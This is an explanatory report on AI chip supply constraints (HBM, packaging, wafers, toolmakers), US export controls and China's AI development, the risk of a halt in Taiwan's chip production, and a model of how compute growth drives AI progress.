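Local opposition could make sites scarcer. The day before the US elections of November 2026, *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) reported that nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new data centers. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, 70 percent of the US data center capacity planned for 2028 was in 13 states, ten of which were about to elect governors. Such pauses would mostly affect sites that do not exist yet, and some of the construction would move elsewhere. The United States is tied for first with the United Arab Emirates in Phillips-Robins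 and Winter-Levy's ranking of countries for data centers, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

### Why the scarcest part sets total output

AI chips need both memory and electricity to work, so whichever input runs out first limits how many chips can be put to use. The table shows a hypothetical month in which each chip needs one processor, eight stacks of memory, one packaging slot and one powered place in a data center.

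| Part | Supply in the month | Chips it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| HBM | 4,800,000 stacks | 600,000 |
| Packaging | 800,000 slots | 800,000 |
| Data centers | 900,000 places | 900,000 |

The industry can use 600,000 chips, and a second processor factory would not raise that number because memory is the limit. If the memory makers raised their output by half, there would be enough memory for 900,000 chips, but the total would rise by only a third, to 800,000, because packaging capacity would then be the limit.

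Epoch AI finds that packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded packaging capacity, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main limit during 2025, and the four big chip designers took nearly all of the world's HBM supply in the second half of the year. Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years. A company that solves its worst supply problem can therefore still get far fewer chips than it hoped for, because another component is also in short supply.

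HBM is the scarcest component, so its makers can charge the most. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of the four designers' component spending rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 percent. Prices explain only part of HBM's increase, because newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has about twice as much as its earlier H200.

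The limit is slightly more flexible than the table suggests. TSMC can store spare processors until memory arrives, and designers can use less HBM or a cheaper kind of memory if they accept a chip that is slower at some tasks. These design changes take time to develop and test, so they help more over two years than over two months.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

HBM is made of DRAM, the type of chip used as working memory in phones and laptops. The three companies that make HBM also make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM, so they have to decide how many wafers to use for HBM and how many for other DRAM.

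One gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as much wafer as one gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to Huxiu. The vertical wires that run through the stack and the many high-speed data connections to the processor take up part of each die, leaving less room for storage. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If a manufacturer bonds 12 layers and each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, only about 89 percent of the stacks will work.

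HBM can cause a shortage of ordinary memory even when no factory makes fewer wafers. Suppose a company has 100 wafers, each of which could hold one unit of ordinary memory, and it moves 30 of them to HBM, which needs three wafers per unit. It now makes 70 units of ordinary memory and 10 of HBM. Total memory has fallen by a fifth, and phone and PC makers have lost 30 percent of their supply.

Memory makers moved production toward AI because AI companies were willing to pay more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that an AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. A cloud company would often rather pay double for memory than leave such a chip unused, but the maker of a $150 phone can't afford to do the same. Data centers also buy ordinary DRAM for the rest of each server. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives a projection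 that data centers will use about 70 percent of the world's memory output in 2026.

Prices rose as a result. Huxiu reports that the prices of some kinds of DRAM rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, and that those of flash memory, which stores files, rose by more than 300 percent in some cases. It gives forecasts that the PC market will shrink by 11 percent in 2026 and the smartphone market by 13 percent. In June, US trade groups for carmakers, retailers, telecommunications companies and medical device makers asked the Trump administration to deal with the shortage.

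The memory shortage came from slow growth in supply as well as AI demand. Memory makers had cut their investment in 2023 and 2024, so little new capacity was due when demand rose. They were also finding it harder to fit more data onto each wafer, a method that had long let them increase output without building new factories.

A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS, and takes roughly three to five years. The owner needs land, permits, water and a large supply of power. Builders then need about two years for a clean room, where the air contains almost no dust and the floor hardly vibrates. Engineers install hundreds of machines, many ordered long in advance, and adjust them for months until enough of the dies work. HBM buyers then test the product before accepting it. Planning can take longer than building. SK Hynix announced its new site at Yongin in 2019,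 but disputes over permits, water and power delayed construction of the first factory until 2025.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by several years. Epoch AI expects HBM to limit the supply of AI chips through 2027. CSIS cites industry forecasts of a wider memory shortage through at least 2027, and SK Hynix thinks it could last until 2030. For processors, Huxiu suggests the imbalance between supply and demand at TSMC may ease in 2027, but TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects shortages to continue into 2027 and beyond, according to Wccftech.

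The forecasts are fairly similar for 2027, because any factory that could add supply by then is already under construction. They differ for later years, which depend on how much AI companies will want to buy. SK Hynix knows its own building plans better than outsiders do, but it benefits when customers believe the shortage will last, because worried customers sign longer contracts at higher prices. Its date for the end of the shortage is therefore best treated as an upper estimate.

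### How two earlier shortages ended

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 began when carmakers, expecting the pandemic to ruin their sales, cancelled orders for chips in spring 2020. Foundries sold the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics, which people were buying to work at home. Car sales recovered within months, but carmakers then had to wait behind other customers for chips. A winter storm in Texas and a factory fire in Japan worsened the shortage in early 2021. The US Commerce Department later surveyed the industry and found that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021.

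During the shortage in 2021, chipmakers shipped about 1.15 trillion chips, a record at the time. Demand had grown even faster, partly because nervous buyers ordered extra.

For most products, the shortage ended when demand fell. People who had bought a laptop in 2020 did not need another in 2022, and manufacturers used up the chips they had stockpiled. The shortage lasted longer for carmakers because many of their chips came from older production lines that few companies wanted to expand. The fall in demand left memory makers with far too much capacity. Samsung's chip division lost about $11 billion in 2023, and SK Hynix lost about $6 billion.

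Nvidia's H100 was in short supply in 2023. Demand had jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and customers waited many months for delivery. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company was short of packaging capacity, not processors, and he expected the problem to last about a year and a half. TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s and closely related H200s in the first quarter of 2023 and about 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, 14 times as many. Some of these replaced older models. In the same data, the total computing power of the Nvidia AI chips sold per quarter rose about ninefold over that period. Delivery times shortened, and by late 2024 some companies were renting out H100s for about $2 an hour, down from as much as $8.

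The H100 shortage ended without a fall in demand for AI, but buyers soon had to wait for the H100's successors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes wafers, packaging and HBM as in short supply since 2023.

The memory shortage will be harder to end by adding supply. In 2023 AI companies were small customers of the wafer and memory makers, so Nvidia could expand several times over by taking capacity from phones and PCs, and only packaging needed to grow quickly. By the end of 2025 AI chips were using nearly all the HBM, and data centers of every kind were on track to use most of the world's memory. Much less capacity is left to take from other buyers, so further growth depends on new factories or on getting more from each wafer.

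### Toolmakers and the reluctance to expand

Chipmakers must buy machines to expand, and some of these machines have only one seller. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced processors and memory. They cost around $200 million each or more, and ASML sold only 44 of them in 2024. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for the machines' mirrors. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan are the largest makers of machines that add and remove material.

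Memory is now so scarce that some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including ASML's machines. This would remove much of SK Hynix's financial risk, but the machines would not arrive any sooner if ASML and Zeiss are already working at full capacity.

Toolmakers have good reason to expand cautiously, because their sales depend on how fast chipmakers grow. Suppose a chipmaker owns 100 machines and buys 20 more in one year and 10 more in the next. Its capacity is still growing, but the toolmaker's sales to it have fallen by half. A mild slowdown in the chip industry can therefore severely reduce sales at ASML and Zeiss.

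Chipmakers face a similar risk because most of a factory's costs do not fall when it makes less. If the owner of a $20 billion factory spreads the cost over five years, the factory costs $4 billion a year, or about $11 million a day, whether or not it makes anything. That is about $3,300 per wafer if the factory makes 100,000 wafers a month, and about $6,700 if it makes half as many. Fuller factories are therefore more profitable. TSMC said in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that higher use of its capacity was one reason its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, had reached 62.3 percent.

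Orders are a poor guide to how much capacity to build. If three cloud companies each need 100 chips but expect to receive only half of what they order, each will order 200. The supplier then receives orders for 600 chips when its customers need 300. If it builds enough capacity for all 600, half will be idle once customers stop worrying and cancel the excess. Huxiu reports that demand for TSMC's advanced capacity is about three times the supply, but for this reason the figure probably overstates what customers would buy if they could get everything they ordered. OpenAI's agreements for its Stargate data centers may also overstate what it will buy. CSIS reports that they cover up to 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, about 40 percent of world output, but OpenAI does not have to buy the maximum.

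According to StatementDog, TSMC's managers said in January 2026 that they had repeatedly checked demand with their customers and with the cloud companies that buy from those customers, and that AI was bringing these companies real growth. Such a check would reveal whether a chip designer was ordering too much, but it would miss a mistake by the cloud companies themselves, such as expecting AI developers to pay for capacity with money that investors later refused to provide.

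Suppliers have been cautious about how much they build. TSMC spent about $36 billion on factories and equipment in 2022 and about $30 billion in each of the next two years, just as demand for AI chips was starting to rise quickly. It has since become less cautious, planning to spend as much as $56 billion in 2026 and then, in July, raising that figure to between $60 billion and $64 billion, according to StatementDog. Most of the factories this money will pay for won't produce chips until 2028 or later.

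Suppliers can earn more when chips are scarce, so they have less reason to add capacity quickly than their customers would like. But if one of the three memory makers holds back too much, it will lose customers to the other two, and the last glut happened partly because all three had expanded at once. Investors seem to think another glut is possible. *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is* (Chuang, 2026) reports that semiconductor shares nearly doubled in the first half of 2026 and then fell sharply.

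### How fast the supply of compute is growing

At 2.5-fold growth a year, the compute in newly sold chips doubles about every nine months. This compute grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia was expanding production of the H100, and so doubled about every five months. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a pause between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

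Compute can grow faster than factory capacity because newer chips do more work. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in its third quarter of 2026 than in its second, but the total compute it shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer TPUs were more powerful.

For AI agents, which work through long tasks with little human help, the gain from newer chips is larger still. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for its stock of compute. Agents have to keep a lot of text in memory, so they often spend more time reading data from it than doing arithmetic. Newer chips have improved most in memory and in the connections between chips, and Li's measure accounts for both. Epoch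 AI expects this pace to slow.

Chips can be in short supply even when supply is growing very fast, if demand is growing faster. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that the world's capacity for inference was growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. If supply and demand both start at 100 and grow at these rates, after a year supply is 340 and demand is 1,000, so about two-thirds of the demand goes unmet.

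The gap between supply and demand is much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's latest chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on how long the requests were, and that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion. These ranges overlap, and the token counts mix small, cheap models with large ones. Better evidence comes from how companies have treated their customers. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowances faster at busy hours in 2026. OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while the number of developers using its coding assistant Codex rose to four million a week. Both companies were rationing compute while still adding more.

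Limits on chip supply may constrain the leading developers more in a few years than they do now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. This was faster than the world's total grew, so OpenAI's share rose. A developer that starts with 10 percent of the world's compute and grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold would need all of the world's compute in about five years. Well before then, its growth would have to slow to the rate at which chip production expands the world's total.

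The world's total AI compute could keep growing even if chip sales fell. At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips from the latest year make up about 60 percent of all the compute in use. Ignoring chips that wear out, the total would still increase by 60 percent over the following year if sales stayed at that year's level, and by 30 percent if they fell by half. It would shrink only if new chips did not make up for those that owners retired. None of the limits on memory, packaging, tools or power comes close to causing that, although a war over Taiwan could.

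## What happens when chips are cut off: China's experience and the risk in Taiwan

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have kept improving their models anyway, and their best models have stayed roughly seven or eight months behind the best American ones. These restrictions are the closest thing to a test of how limited hardware affects AI progress, but they are much milder than the worldwide shortage that a halt in Taiwan's chip production would cause.

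### The export controls

Besides restricting finished chips, the controls cut China off from the equipment it would need to make advanced chips and from components for building that equipment, according to *Ball game's over*, from the Washington research institute Brookings. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers, but the government then restricted several of those.

| Date | Change |
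|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts chips such as the H100. Nvidia offers China the H800, which exchanges data with other chips more slowly. |
| October 2023 | The US restricts the H800. Nvidia designs the H20, with about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. |
| December 2024 | The US restricts sales of HBM to China. |
| April 2025 | The US requires licenses for the H20, then agrees within months to grant them. |
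| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of the faster H200, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. |
| November 2026 | The US restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. |

The H200 decision was a large concession. The Institute for Progress, another Washington research group, estimated that Chinese developers could use chips of the H200's generation to build training systems as capable as American ones for about 50 percent more money. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

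The November 2026 rule, by contrast, tightened export restrictions. It covers data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under US arms embargoes, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which cites a CNN report. Sellers also now need licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026), too recently to have affected any Chinese model now in use.

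### How much compute Chinese developers had

In May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). China had about 15 percent in Epoch AI's survey of large AI clusters that year, an American advantage of about five to one. These figures are based on where the chips are, so China's share leaves out the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

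The difference in new chips is larger. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, which favors strict controls, cites Institute for Progress estimates of 2026 production of about 6.89 million B300-equivalents (like H100-equivalents, but with Nvidia's B300 as the unit) for the US and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The US figure is 43 to 111 times Huawei's. This ratio overstates the difference in chips available to American and Chinese developers, because China also imports and smuggles chips, and American companies sell many of theirs abroad.

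In October 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. The ratio would fall below four to one if the US government allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newest generation, to China. The government approved the older H200 instead, so the actual ratio for 2026 is probably between these two estimates, and most likely above ten to one.

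Single training runs differ by similar amounts. The table uses data from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. Compute is given in trillions of trillions of arithmetic operations. The American figures are much less certain than the Chinese ones.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
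| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | August 2025 | 3.6 | 138.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

Six months after Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3.1 matched it with about 1 percent of the compute. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, used about a sixteenth as much compute as GPT-5 and scored five points lower. The two Grok models also scored lower than GPT-5 despite using far more compute, so the differences partly reflect how well each company used its compute. These figures exclude the experiments before the final training run.

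### The gap between Chinese and American models

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models reached a given score on its index an average of seven months after American models, with a minimum lag of four months and a maximum of 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scored 144.6, close to the 144.9 that OpenAI's o4-mini had scored about seven and a half months earlier, in April.

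The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the next major Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI used a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 AI models on 16 sets of tasks. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 for ability and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

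On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looks comparable to American models that were only two months old. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants the United States to lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and some were unpublished, so no developer could have trained on them. DeepSeek also concedes a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

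News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which has been shrinking. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. But the percentage depends heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent on a mathematics contest where GPT-5.5 scored 100, a gap of 3 percent. On rewriting programs in another programming language, the same models scored 44 and 78, a gap of 44 percent.

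There is no clear evidence that the lag grew before the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of seven months and CAISI's of eight come from different tests and are too close to show a trend. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by only four months on average. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so on this measure the Chinese lag is at most four months. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, placed Moonshot's July model well below the leading models at hacking tasks. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests it might widen because American companies now use AI to speed up the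 development of their next models.

### Doing more with less compute

Chinese developers reduced the number of operations a model needs. In a step called attention, a language model compares each token with the others to find the relevant ones. For a text of 100,000 tokens, comparing every token with every other takes 10 billion comparisons. If the model first picks the 2,000 most relevant tokens for each one, it needs only 200 million, although picking them also takes some computation. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), says such methods cut the cost of these calculations about tenfold. He thinks Chinese developers found them because they had less compute, while American developers at first "just" used more of it.

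Another method is to use only part of the model for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 22 billion of them at a time. This reduces arithmetic by about 90 percent, but the chips still need enough memory to store the whole model.

DeepSeek also trained its V3 model of 2024 mostly with 8-bit numbers, instead of the 16-bit numbers developers usually used. The 8-bit numbers take up half the memory and let the same chip do about twice as many operations per second. Rounding errors can ruin a training run, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive calculations in more precise formats. Its engineers also reserved part of each H800 for managing communication, to make up for the slower connections that the export rules had imposed.

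DeepSeek's technical report says training V3 took about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The dollar figure became famous, but DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and experiments.

Some of these savings reached customers. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven sets of tasks. Depending on the set, it cost from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

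### Learning from American models

In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies that distilled American models without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of opening more than 24,000 fake accounts and using them for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to the law and security website Just Security. In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory reported by CyberScoop, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". China's foreign ministry called the accusations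 groundless.

If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, together they would provide 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion used in DeepSeek-V3's main training. Distillation could not have replaced that training. It is more useful in the later stages, when a developer needs good examples of how to reason through a problem or use software, and producing them independently takes many failed attempts and a lot of compute. Nobody has published a measurement of how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation, and the public figures don't prove the agencies' claim that it was the core of the strategy.

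### Stockpiles, rented compute and smuggling

The investment fund behind DeepSeek had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the first export controls. Other Chinese companies bought H800s and H20s while they could. According to CSIS, TSMC made more than two million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips before it discovered that an intermediary was sending them to Huawei.

Chinese companies also rented chips in other countries. The controls mostly restricted where chips could be shipped, so a data center in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best products and lease them to a Chinese developer. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this. Some chips sold abroad may also have been sent on to China. Since 2024, US investigators have been looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, as part of a wider search for diverted chips.

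### China's own chips

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and China's largest foundry, SMIC, now makes most of their processors. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints each fine layer in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* still estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

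Huawei can't turn that many dies into finished chips because it doesn't have enough HBM. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. About three 910Cs match one B300 in peak arithmetic performance, so the estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents corresponds to roughly 200,000 to 500,000 910Cs, which would need 1.5 million to 4 million stacks.

Futurum estimates that CXMT, the Chinese company trying to supply this memory, is one generation behind South Korea's SK Hynix. In 2026, CXMT began shipping the kind of memory that SK Hynix had shipped in volume in 2024. This suggests that the technology is less of an obstacle for CXMT than producing enough working stacks, which the three companies that dominate the market needed years to learn.

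Chinese companies now run some leading models on domestic chips and have started to train some on them, according to *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face also notes that China's chip development sped up as American export controls became stricter. The controls may therefore limit Chinese compute more in the 2020s than in the 2030s.

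### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's paper on V3.2 attributes that model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies could devote a great deal of compute to research, while his team used most of its own to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

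These statements deserve some weight, because companies do not usually disclose weaknesses to customers and investors. They are also consistent with the rationing that American developers have described, although Chinese research teams had much less compute to begin with.

### Why the test is imperfect

The controls did not cut off all access to chips, as the rented data centers and diverted chips show. They slowed the growth of Chinese compute but did not stop it, and no Chinese developer had to work for several years with a fixed number of chips.

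Chinese developers were short of money as well as chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Part of China's lag would probably remain even if the United States lifted every restriction. But Alibaba might have planned to spend more if it could have bought the chips, so the effects of the two shortages are hard to separate.

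Chinese developers could learn from a leader abroad, and this is the most important difference between their situation and a worldwide shortage. Suppose an American company tries ten expensive ideas and one works. A Chinese company that reads about the result, or studies the model's outputs, can skip the other nine. If it always stays seven months behind, it improves as fast as the leader, even with a tenth of the compute. Its speed then depends partly on the leader's experiments. In a worldwide shortage, nobody could run those experiments, so followers would soon have no new results to copy.

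China's experience is good evidence that developers can get much more from a given chip when they have to, and that a country can stay within a year of the leaders with far less compute. But it is weak evidence that the leaders could keep up their pace with fewer chips.

### A halt in Taiwan's production

How long Taiwan stopped making chips would depend on the cause. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines working again within ten hours. A Chinese blockade could last months. Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so a blockade might close its factories even if nobody attacked them. A war could destroy factories that take years to replace.

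A 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association found that 92 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors was in Taiwan and the rest was in South Korea. TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan, as is nearly all of the CoWoS packaging that joins AI processors to their memory.

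The Arizona plant began volume production in late 2024 and can make processors for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. A wafer holds about 60 dies of the size Nvidia uses, and a B300 needs two. TSMC originally planned 20,000 wafers a month for this plant. If every wafer went to Nvidia and two-thirds of the dies worked, the plant would make enough dies for 400,000 B300s a month, or 4.8 million a year. This is an upper limit, since other customers use the plant too, but it is about 70% of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents estimated for all US production in 2026.

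Those processors can't be used until they are packaged. When the plant produced its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan to be packaged. Amkor, an American company, plans to open a packaging factory in Arizona in early 2028, and TSMC is planning its own. TSMC's second Arizona plant, which will use the 3-nanometer process needed for Nvidia's Rubin chips, should begin volume production in the second half of 2027. Its existing plant in Japan and the one it is building in Germany are for older types of chips.

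Samsung and Intel can make and package advanced processors outside Taiwan, but a chip designer would first have to adapt its TSMC design to the new manufacturer's process, test it and wait for capacity, which usually takes more than a year. A long halt in Taiwan before 2028 would reduce the supply of new AI chips to a small fraction of what buyers expect, even if the Korean HBM factories and the Arizona plant kept running. After 2028 the damage would be smaller but still severe. TSMC expects about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity to be in Arizona once it finishes all the plants planned there as of 2025.

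Published estimates of the damage cover the whole economy:

| Study | Scenario | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | Taiwan's foundries stop for one year | Electronics makers lose about $500 billion in revenue |
| Same study | Taiwan's foundries never reopen | Replacing them takes at least three years and $350 billion |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | More than $2 trillion in economic activity at risk |
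| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | About $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world output |

The three-year estimate is probably too low now, because Taiwan has built many more advanced factories since 2021 and the companies that make the necessary machines already have trouble meeting ordinary demand. In a recession as large as Bloomberg's figure implies, AI developers could also lose investors and customers at the same time as their chip supply.

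### New chips and installed chips

If chip production in Taiwan halted, customers would still receive finished chips from warehouses and ships for some weeks before deliveries stopped. Chips already in data centers elsewhere would keep working, so TSMC's closure would not take ChatGPT or Claude offline.

If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, 100 units today will become 260 after one year and 676 after two. If the supply of new chips stopped completely, there would still be about 100 units, minus the chips that failed. Developers would have 38 percent of the compute they had expected after one year and 15 percent after two. Chip rental prices would rise sharply, and each developer would have to choose between serving customers and training new models.

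If Taiwan's chip production halted, China would lose less of its supply of new chips than the United States would, because SMIC makes Huawei's processors on the mainland. Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's in a normal year, but after a halt it could be one of the largest sources of new AI chips in the world. American developers would still have several times as much installed compute, and Huawei would need years to make up that difference at its 2026 rate of production. Huawei's output would also depend on how long SMIC could keep its foreign machines running without parts and service from their makers.

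## How much AI progress depends on more computing power

Unlike Chinese developers, who could learn from American ones, the leading developers have nobody ahead of them to copy. If their compute grew more slowly, they would need better methods to progress as quickly, and finding better methods also takes compute. A lasting slowdown in compute would therefore very probably slow AI progress. The size of the effect is uncertain, mainly because AI systems now do some of the research.

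### A model in which progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that AI progress slows in proportion to compute growth, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon does too. The growth rate here is the number of doublings per year, so compute that quadruples every year would instead double every year if its growth rate halved. Developers would still get more compute each year, but less than they would have had without the slowdown.

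Their model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(AC)

Y is the time horizon at 50 percent success, C is the compute used for training, and A stands for the quality of the methods. If A doubles, a developer gets the same result from half the compute. AC is therefore "effective compute", and F converts it into a time horizon. The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

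The left side is how fast A rises, and E is the compute used for experiments. The number λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

1. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate. Better methods lower it, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.
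2. If E grows steadily, these two effects come into balance, mostly within months. From then on, A grows λ/β times as fast as E.
3. If a developer always divides its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total. The growth rates of A and AC are then proportional to that of total compute.
4. From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates. In this model, that can happen only if every doubling of AC multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to that of compute too.

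Suppose λ equals β, and the time horizon doubles with every two doublings of effective compute. If compute doubles twice a year, better methods add another two doublings, so effective compute doubles four times and the time horizon doubles twice. If compute doubles only once a year, better methods add only one more doubling, so effective compute doubles twice and the time horizon doubles once.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and time horizon on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same methods but differ in size and training compute, so A stays fixed while C varies. They estimated most of the time horizons from the models' scores on other tests, then fitted a single slope to 30 data points. The slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared (an R-squared of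 0.906).

The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicts, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest and wasted some compute. When the researchers corrected for this, the R-squared rose to 0.949.

They do not consider this test decisive, because it covers only two families and the line may still flatten at the top. The test also supports only the first equation. It holds the methods fixed, so it doesn't test whether more experimental compute leads to better methods, which account for half of the progress in the example above.

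Having more researchers may also lead to better methods. Compute and the number of researchers have grown together, so their effects are hard to separate using the historical trend. Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the second equation in an appendix. Suppose compute and staff have grown at the same rate and matter equally for finding methods, and λ again equals β. If compute growth halves while hiring continues as before, progress falls to about 63 percent of its old pace instead of 50 percent. A chip shortage would therefore slow progress less than a loss of funding that reduced compute growth by the same amount and also slowed hiring.

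### The forecast and how it has fared

Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their forecast, AI can do one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

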